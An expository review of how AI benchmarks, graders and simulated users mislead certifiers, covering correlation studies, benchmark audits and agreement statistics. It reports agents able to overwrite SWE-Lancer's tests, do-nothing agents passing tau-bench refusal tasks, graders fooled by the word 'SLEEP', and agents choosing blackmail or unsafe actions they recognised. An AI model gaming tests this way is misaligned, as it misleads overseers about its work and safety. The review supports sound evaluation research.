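The honesty quiz correlates at 0.70 with the policy quiz but at only 0.35 with the other honesty test. If the tests measured what their names suggest, the two honesty tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of policy. The honesty quiz therefore mostly measures skill at quizzes, and a high score on it is weak evidence that an agent will be honest with a customer. A tester who used only quizzes could not discover this because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a single format makes it impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the trait.

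Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the check to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. Because these benchmarks weren't designed to cover every combination of trait and format, the researchers grouped them by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they rank models. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with one another. If a certificate lists "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate findings, both may therefore reflect the same thing.

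Format had a measurable effect in the three groups that used more than one format. Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to the correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found that sharing a format had twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations. Similarly, in tests of social bias, they found that models' rankings on a benchmark's gender questions were closer to their rankings on its race questions than to their rankings on another benchmark's gender questions.

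The study does not remove the general factor before comparing concepts, so it could have missed real but small differences between reasoning and knowledge. This weakness counts against its main finding, but the results held when the researchers analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

### Rating what a task demands

Another approach is to describe tasks in enough detail to predict results on new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a widely used version, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Its rubrics rate each item on scales for particular demands, such as forming abstractions or knowing a subject. A rating of 0 means almost no demand of that kind, and ratings can exceed 5. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version applied 18 scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

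To build a model's profile, a tester runs it on the rated items and plots its success rate against the demand level on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success, provided the item's other demands are lower. One model in the 2025 study had an ability of 4.3 on a knowledge scale. If its success rate followed a logistic curve with a slope of 2 (an invented figure), it would pass about 93% of items at level 3 and 20% at level 5.

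Item response theory estimates how hard an item is from which models pass it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that a rubric can rate an item before any model has tried it. Rating items in advance would be useful to a certifier. For example, a shop could rate a sample of customers' requests and compare them with the agent's profile to identify the kinds of request most likely to go wrong. A second statistical model, which ADeLe's developers call an assessor, can predict the chance of success on each item from all its demands.

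A capability profile gives little information about demands that the rated items lack. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 items and found none at level 5 on any scale and only a small proportion at level 4. Every item required language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2. Fewer than half required social cognition, the understanding of other people, which a customer-service agent needs constantly. If a job makes higher demands than the test items do, the certifier is extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

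### Whether capable models behave better

Demand scales measure what a model can do, while many safety questions are about what it tends to do. On one view, however, many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. According to Desai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and others found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could then report progress on safety after only making its model more capable.

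Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the passage. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model.

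Results for agents were more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two academic exams, MMLU and GPQA. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60), but avoided blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability was almost unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards (0.08). When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. Exam scores therefore predict conduct poorly, and even the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

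Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability can depend on which of its numbers a developer reports. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 has another flaw. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

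F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, this is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A weak agent can also look safe because it fails at harmful tasks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt improves its safety score. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, 0.89, yet it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. Certifying that model as safe based on AgentHarm would be risky if a later version kept the same tendencies and became more competent.

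AgentHarm scores correlated with scores on a separate jailbreak test at 0.72 after adjusting for capability, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some transfer between them is reasonable to expect. There is much less reason to expect a score on recognising danger to predict a score on avoiding it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

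Estimating any of these correlations reliably takes more models than most studies have. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

An average score can also hide a decline in conduct. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models in conversations with another language model playing a person in distress, and scored them on nine qualities. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. A one-sentence instruction to listen rather than solve the problem raised GPT-5's score by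 3.46, so the model could hold back advice but did not do so by default. The judges were language models whose agreement with human ratings was weak (about 0.4, and lower after a correction for ties), so the size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment still gives a certifier a reason to hold an agent's instructions fixed as well as its model, because the instruction changed GPT-5's conduct more than the new model generation did.

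### A theory of capability, or a sample of the job

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state a theory of capability before they interpret any score. An average score already implies one, since it treats every question as equally informative. Other theories can give different answers from the same results. In a "cognitive diagnostic" model, for instance, each item requires certain skills:

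chance of passing = 1 − s with all the required skills, or g without them

Here s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. The water-bottle refund might require reading the policy and doing arithmetic. If an agent fails it, the tester's conclusion about which skill is missing depends on the agent's other results and on the assumed list of skills.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks to show how much the choice of theory matters. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning rose when the theory included knowledge of the world as a separate skill, because some of the errors could then be attributed to that skill instead. Jo and Wilson propose that every evaluation include a card stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which conditions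 the tester held fixed, and whether the conclusions still hold under another theory.

A shop could estimate an agent's failure rate without knowing what social reasoning is, by running the agent on a random sample of real requests and counting the failures. The clean-record formula then gives a limit on the failure rate without any assumption about hidden abilities. Jo and Wilson accept that performance in use is the final test of an evaluation, but argue that a theory helps explain what a score does and doesn't predict.

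For a narrow certificate, the shop has the better argument. A theory of capability becomes necessary when the certificate covers requests that the sample did not include, and even drawing the sample requires some theory of the job. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) built *L2-Bench* to test whether models can help with language teaching. They first divided the work into 12 competencies and 31 subcompetencies, then wrote more than 1,000 tasks with the help of AI. They asked 221 practitioners to check the benchmark, who rated the tasks' authenticity at 4.42 out of 5. But the tasks are not a random sample of teachers' requests, so the best model's score of 85.5% does not estimate how often it would satisfy a teacher. The large models scored only 70% to 73% on the hard tasks, so a different mix of tasks would have produced a different headline score.

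Correlations between benchmarks can still reduce testing. If the refund shop wants its agent to handle gift cards as well, general scores can help it choose which models to try first. But the shop would have to test the agent on gift-card requests, because the best of these predictions is off by about half a standard deviation. That is too imprecise to justify strong confidence that an agent will make fewer than one unauthorised payment in a thousand conversations.

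## Audits of tasks, answer keys and graders

All the error bars and correlations so far are calculated from graded results, so a mistake in the tasks, answer keys or graders affects them too. Repeating a test doesn't reveal such mistakes. Somebody has to check the tasks themselves, and since 2025 several teams have done this for widely used benchmarks.

### The agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks for two properties. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their documentation.

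Their most striking example comes from τ-bench. Some of its customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database has not changed. An agent that sends only empty replies doesn't change the database either, so it passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline half and 6% of the retail half. On the airline half, the empty replies would therefore outscore an agent using GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

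The do-nothing agent gets a respectable average because the average mixes requests an agent should grant with requests it should refuse. A test set in a refund shop can avoid this by reporting the two separately. The do-nothing agent would then score 100% on the requests it should refuse and 0% on the returns it should grant.

SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, let agents write to the folder that held its tests, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving a task. KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics chips, checks each program on random numbers but never varies the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench therefore overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

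Flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. Changes to those sites after OSWorld's release broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points. Since the errors go in both directions and vary in size, a tester can't correct for them by adjusting every score by the same amount.

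Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and tried it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One attack uses the SLEEP command to make a database pause, but the grader only checked whether the word "SLEEP" appeared in the log. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere, which inflated scores by 32.5%. For another kind of attack, trial runs passed so consistently that the team suspected a bug. Agents could reach the target server by a shortcut, and success rates fell by 10% after the team removed it.

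Developers can also apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied it to its own benchmark of scientific machine learning and reported that the main gap was the lack of a human researcher's score for comparison. Self-assessment is useful, but a developer who missed a shortcut while building a benchmark may well miss it again while filling in the checklist.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

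SWE-bench Verified came from an audit in 2024, when OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

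The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of problems, the tests check for work that the description doesn't specify. One such problem comes from a code change that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one.

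The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 problems. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures may have had little to do with the models' coding skill.

OpenAI selected problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems. The selection also made it hard to find tests with the opposite fault, accepting a wrong fix. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents had passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems without fixing them correctly, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

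OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

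The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes can explain some of these passes, since the engineers chose this as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). In the other cases, either the model met an unstated requirement, perhaps by guessing or remembering it, or the engineers judged the task too harshly.

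The agents found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers, but they missed many of the weak tests, flagging them in only 4.1% of the benchmark. A certifier should worry most about weak tests, because an agent that ought to fail can pass them.

### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena* (2023) gives agents 812 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, such as shops and discussion forums. It originally graded written answers by searching them for certain text or by asking GPT-4 to judge them, and other tasks by inspecting the site afterwards. According to Zhu and colleagues, the text search did not penalize irrelevant extra material, and GPT-4 accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". They estimate that such faults overstated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

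*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of WebArena. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the text search with comparisons that accept different ways of writing the same value. When a task changes something on a site, the grader now checks the site's stored data. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, agents must also return a status code. An agent that can't complete a task has to give a reason, such as a missing item or a lack of permission, so an empty reply no longer passes. For the one agent the developers tested, the repairs cut the number of wrongly failed runs by about 11%.

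Some repairs introduced new assumptions. For certain tasks, the grader looks for a specific request from a web browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that uses the sites' programming interfaces instead of a browser, so it needed a different grader to compare that agent fairly with an ordinary one. Some tasks also became unusable over time. *Web$hell* (2026) could use only 789 of the 812 tasks because a copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need was no longer available to download.

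Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a shorter, 165-task version of WebArena and reviewed by hand every run that the automatic grader had marked as failed. In each configuration, the grader had missed between 9 and 14 real successes, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. It typically missed them because a correct answer was in an unexpected format or because its rule didn't detect a correct change.

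These errors also distorted comparisons between configurations. Two configurations differed only in the agent's step limit, which was 15 in one and 25 in the other. The automatic grader passed 49 tasks with the 15-step limit and 43 with the 25-step limit, which suggests that the extra steps did harm. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so a developer who trusted the automatic scores would have investigated a problem that barely existed.

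The review covered only failed runs, so it could raise a score but never lower it. The true scores may be below the corrected ones if the grader also passed some runs by mistake. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, found similar false failures in its own benchmark. In one task, the agent must join two data files, but the instructions don't specify how to handle their header rows, so several different results are correct.

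Faulty items limit how low a failure rate a test can certify. The refund agent must complete 2,995 conversations without a recorded failure to support the claim that it issues an unconfirmed refund in at most one conversation in a thousand, so one wrong answer key would make a flawless agent fail.

### What the tests leave out

A benchmark with no errors can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether each benchmark's tasks represent the ability in its name. It found that this property, called construct validity, was low overall, and it published a checklist for developers. Low construct validity matters most when the name is broad. A test of "reasoning" made up of school mathematics problems may be excellent evidence of ability in school mathematics but not of reasoning in general.

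Suites also leave out whole subjects. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities and tendencies in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. Questions about hallucination (inventing false information) made up 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and questions about reliable performance made up 31.2%. No question covered the abilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as evading human oversight, self-replicating and developing other AI systems autonomously.

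This result covers only public question sets as of 2025. The mapping did not include the private tests that developers and government institutes run for some of these abilities. The result still matters to certifiers, because a company that tested its model on every one of these questions would have no evidence about loss of control. Better statistics can't help, since there are no scores to analyse.

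### Measuring agreement between graders

When people or language models grade the answers, an audit has to check the graders as well, usually by having two or more of them grade the same answers and calculating how well they agree.

The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders read 100 of the refund agent's conversations and mark those that break the shop's policy:

| | Grader B: no violation | Grader B: violation |
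|---|---|---|
| Grader A: no violation | 91 | 4 |
| Grader A: violation | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 conversations, which sounds excellent. But each marks only 5% as violations, so they would agree on most conversations even if they marked them at random. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders exceed chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

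Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The low value reflects a real problem, because the graders agreed about only one of the nine conversations in which at least one of them saw a violation.

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed graders who put every item into categories. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha is more general and starts from disagreement:

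α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha also comes to 0.16 in the example. It can be calculated when some grades are missing, and on an ordered scale a disagreement between a 1 and a 5 can be weighted more heavily than one between a 4 and a 5. Alpha can fall below zero if graders disagree more than chance would predict.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, much like the dependability coefficient for a single grader. Suppose one grader gives three conversations 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, but the form of the ICC that measures absolute agreement is only 0.33, because the second grader always gives two more points.

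### How often papers report agreement

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and related topics. By the survey's own coding, 26 papers gave no statistic on agreement between graders and another five gave only a raw percentage, so 31 did not correct for chance agreement. Caban gives this total as 26, which leaves out the five papers with only a raw percentage.

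Caban checked the coding by having three language models from different companies read all 55 papers. Caban and the models agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.834), but much less on whether the statistic suited the study. Caban judged that 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported their statistic incompletely or gave none. The alpha for that judgement was only 0.549, and the four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban therefore treats the 80% as an expert estimate and bases the argument on the 26 papers.

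The share in the whole field could be quite different from 80%, because Caban chose papers to illustrate particular kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers graded nothing, and leaving them out reduces the figure to 78%. When the models were asked to quote the sentence behind each decision, 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper.

Even the count of 26 needs some care, because it includes τ-bench and SWE-bench, which grade by fixed rules. Caban acknowledges that agreement between graders is undefined when there is only one rule. A fairer criticism would be that these benchmarks do not compare their rule with human judgement.

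*WebArena Verified* shows that good practice is feasible. Two people independently labelled each task's type and whether it was ambiguous, and their kappa was 0.83. But nobody has published a similar figure for whether the benchmark's graders correctly judge agents' success.

### Language models as graders

A language model can be a poor grader because it gives the same answer different grades on different runs, because its grades differ from those of other models, or because they differ from people's grades. Repeating the grading reduces only the first problem.

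Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. The median rates per question were much lower, at 4% and 6%, but about a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. The two models reached the same majority verdict on 76% of questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

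The test was deliberately hard, since the two answers were almost equally good. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between attempts, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. A majority of 11 votes matched the model's 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. This helps in deciding how many votes to collect, but the 50-vote verdict could itself be wrong.

Scores vary more between different models than between repeated gradings by one model. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to grade the same answers ten times. Its scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between three models from different companies grading the same answers. Agreement among the three models, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, depending on the quality they were grading.

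The models disagreed because they applied different standards for faithfulness to a source. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the samples because it accepted a claim only if the source stated it outright, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted reasonable inferences. Either standard could be right for a public office, but the office has to choose one and write it into the instructions.

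Precise instructions don't always make graders agree. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models to score the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 qualities. The average rank correlation between models was 0.52 overall, 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. The lowest, 0.23, was for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count names, dates, amounts and other specific words and divide by the length of the text. A clear rule doesn't help much if the grader can't apply it accurately, and counting over thousands of words is a job for ordinary software.

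Averaging the scores from all seven models gave rankings with a generalizability coefficient of at least 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures. Dependability reached 0.80 on only five, so a panel that ranks well may still be unable to apply a pass mark reliably. Agreement between two models was no higher in cases where both reported high confidence.

Model graders' agreement with people varies just as widely. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as graders after small changes to the instructions, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. No model met the paper's standards of consistency on every criterion. Correlations with human scores were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images. Yet the image graders had the highest reliability coefficients in the study, from 0.80 to 0.96, so they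 were consistently measuring something other than what people meant by quality.

Most of these experiments used older or cheaper models. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer, stronger models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. A certifier should therefore measure its chosen grader directly rather than rely on a figure from a study of other models.

### When the experts disagree

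Comparing a language model with people assumes that the people agree. Caban cites a 2026 study by Jafari and others in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health. Their intraclass correlation coefficients were between 0.087 and 0.295, and their alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance.

Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If their disagreements were independent, the panel would need 10 members to reach a reliability of 0.80 with an ICC of 0.295, and 42 with an ICC of 0.087, by the standard formula for combining graders. But the disagreements may come from different views of what a safe answer is. A large panel would then give a stable average of those views, and its members could still reject the highest-scoring answer.

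Low agreement among psychiatrists also limits any comparison with a language model. If the psychiatrists' errors were random, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.54 (the square root of 0.295) with one such psychiatrist. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the model is a bad grader, that the human scores are noisy, or both. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how much the human graders agree with each other.

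Caban concludes that "safe" needs a more precise definition before anyone can measure it reliably. Most readers could agree on narrower questions, such as whether an answer gave a crisis line's number to a person who mentioned suicide. A certificate limited to such questions would be more reliable, but it would leave out much of what psychiatrists care about.

### Why a fixed rule can be consistent and wrong

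A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time it grades the same answer, so agreement statistics can't reveal its mistakes. Caban gives the example of a rule that passes any answer about the capital of France if it contains the word "Paris". The rule passes an answer that says the capital is Madrid, not Paris. The SLEEP check in CVE-Bench failed because it also relied on a sign of success that can appear without success.

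The remedy is to compare the rule's grades with people's grades on a sample of real runs. Caban reports that in a 2026 study by Gurram, two people graded the work of agents that use software tools and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A text-search rule had a kappa of 0.049 with each of them, which is hardly better than chance. A single language model used as a grader reached 0.567. A panel of three did worse, at 0.432, so adding graders helps only if the new ones are good enough.

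A tester can also apply the rule to runs whose correct grade is already known. An agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires action, and so should one that prints the whole database. A solution written by the task's author should pass, and so should a few correct solutions that take a different route. These checks take little effort and would have caught most of the faults in this section. They can miss faults like the one in the water-bottle item, because a tester would think to include an agent that refunds without confirmation only if they already suspected that the rule didn't check for confirmation.

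### Can the faults be multiplied?

Caban proposes a single limit on the validity of an evaluation that has several weak stages:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks match the intended ability, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. The formula is appealing because it shows how three stages that each look acceptable can combine into a poor test.

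Caban says this is a conceptual model, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the stages fail independently, but if one company's models write the tasks, play the customers and grade the results, they may share biases, which would make the product too optimistic.

V₁, V₂ and V₃ also have different units, since V₁ comes from a distance between two mixes of tasks, V₂ is an intraclass correlation and V₃ is a kappa or an alpha. Their product is therefore not a percentage, and multiplying a score of 82% by 0.42 doesn't estimate an agent's real ability. An intraclass correlation also falls when the agents are nearly equal, for the same reason that G does, so the product could drop even if the test had not changed.

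A low V₁ doesn't always mean the test score is wrong. In the refund shop, suppose 70% of real requests are ordinary returns and 30% are gift returns, but the test has equal numbers of each. The distance between the mixes is 0.2, so V₁ is 0.8. If the agent passes 90% of both kinds, it scores 90% on the test and in the shop. If it passes every ordinary return and no gift returns, it scores 50% on the test and 70% in the shop, an error of 20 points.

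Twenty points is the most that this mismatch can cause, and here a proved limit does exist. If d is the distance between the mixes and e is the share of test runs that the grader gets wrong, then

|test score − true pass rate in use| ≤ d + e

With d at 0.20 and e at 0.05, the score is within 25 percentage points of the truth, apart from sampling error and any difference between simulated and real customers. This limit is the sum of d and e, and it holds even if the faults are not independent. It is a worst case because errors can partly cancel, as they may in WebArena, where the grader passed some failed attempts and rejected some successful ones.

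Caban applied the multiplied version to five benchmark configurations and could not complete the calculation for any of them. Four used fixed rules, for which V₃ is undefined. The fifth, the original WebArena, used a language-model grader that nobody had checked against people. Some of the other inputs are doubtful. The rows for τ-bench's retail half use a V₁ of 0.62, which comes from the 38% of airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Such an agent passes 6% of retail tasks, which would give 0.94. For SWE-bench Verified, Caban uses 41% as the share of leaderboard positions that better tests changed, but Zhu and colleagues give 24%. Both figures count changed positions, which is different from measuring the share of bad tasks.

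The formula is therefore best read as a reminder to check the tasks, the simulated users and the grader separately, because a good result for one can't make up for a bad result for another.

### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

The audits found faults in every kind of test, but the faults differ in kind, and so do the ways to fix them.

| What the test covers | Grader | Finding | Most useful repair |
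|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software issues | Automated tests | Serious faults in 59.4% of 138 hard problems (OpenAI) | Correct the tests and descriptions |
| Using websites | Rules for answers and stored data | 5 to 8 points of real success missed (Gan and colleagues) | Accept every valid result |
| Airline customer service | Database comparison | A do-nothing agent passes 38% of tasks (Zhu and colleagues) | Score refusals separately |
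| Facts in short answers | Three language models | Alpha of 0.68 (Dalerci and colleagues) | Use several graders |
| Facts in summaries | Three language models | Alpha of 0.55 (Dalerci and colleagues) | Define what counts as accurate |
| Image quality | Language models | Almost no correlation with people (Choi and colleagues) | Use human graders |
| Safety of mental-health answers | Psychiatrists | ICC of 0.09 to 0.30 (Caban, citing Jafari) | Agree on a definition first |

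When answers can be checked, the grader makes the same mistakes in every run. Repeated testing therefore doesn't reveal them, but each can be fixed permanently with one correction that anyone can verify. When grading takes judgement, repeated grading reveals at least some of the error, but there may be no correct answer key to fix it with.

The line between the two depends on the question as much as on the capability. Factual accuracy is easier to grade in a short answer than in a summary, because people can disagree about what a fair summary would include. In customer service, two people reading the refund agent's conversations could easily disagree about whether it was polite enough, but they should almost always agree on whether the customer said yes before the agent sent the money. A certifier can require a kappa for the second question, have people check a sample of the grader's decisions,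 and leave politeness out of the certificate.

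## Field studies: whether test scores predict results in use

The refund shop wants to know how an agent will do with its customers, but even a suite with sound tasks and accurate graders measures the agent under test conditions. Studies of predictive validity compare agents' test scores with their results in use.

Test scores can rank systems correctly but misstate how often each one succeeds in use. Suppose three refund agents score 60%, 70% and 80% in testing, then succeed with 45%, 55% and 65% of customers. A buyer could use the test to choose the best agent. But it would be a poor basis for a certificate with a pass mark of 70%, because two agents would pass and neither would succeed with 70% of customers. Most field studies cover only one or a few systems, so they provide much more evidence about whether scores match success rates in use than about whether they rank systems correctly.

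### Customers who are not language models

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of that model matters by changing only the customer and keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points by changing only the customer model.

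They then gave the customer's part to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person played four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had passed in none of five simulated runs to those it had passed in all five. There were about 40 people in most groups, which the researchers defined by country or by dialect and age. Their measure of how well simulation predicts results with people is a calibration error:

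error = Σ w_i × |success with people at level i − success in simulation at level i|

where w_i is the share of the human conversations at level i.

The error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The simulated average is 50% by design, so the simulation was nearly right on average for SAE speakers but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 18 to 34, the errors were 13.0 points for SAE, 15.6 for Kenya, 17.6 for Nigeria, and 18.9 for both India and AAVE.

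The calibration errors are probably overestimated. A group of 40 people produced about 27 conversations at each level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of about seven points by chance. Sorting tasks by their results in five simulated runs inflates the errors further. An agent that failed a task all five times may have been partly unlucky, and it will tend to do better on that task next time, whoever plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on easier ones, which is the pattern this effect would produce. The effect can't explain the gap between dialects, because all the groups had the same tasks.

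*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a newer agent, also found a gap. It had 451 people play customers in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to those models' trouble following the script.

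The simulated customers were mostly too helpful. GPT-4o was brief in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for people, and polite in 49.0%, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers at the start, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. The agent then has to ask for the rest, a skill that a test with a helpful simulator hardly measures.

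On calibration, though, the best simulators were close to people. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 8.1 points between groups of human participants, compared with 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did, so a newer model is not necessarily a better stand-in. Instructing a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably reduce the error either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, such instructions raised one model's error from 18 points to 29, although Seshadri and colleagues had some success by asking for less politeness.

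Participants' judgments of success also differed from τ-bench's grades. They considered 70.6% of the conversations graded as failures successful, and 33% of those graded as passes unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were about as likely to call a conversation successful after a fail as after a pass. Customers aren't necessarily better judges than the grader, because they will probably consider a refund a success even if the shop's policy forbids it. A certificate for the refund agent would need separate requirements for policy compliance and customer satisfaction.

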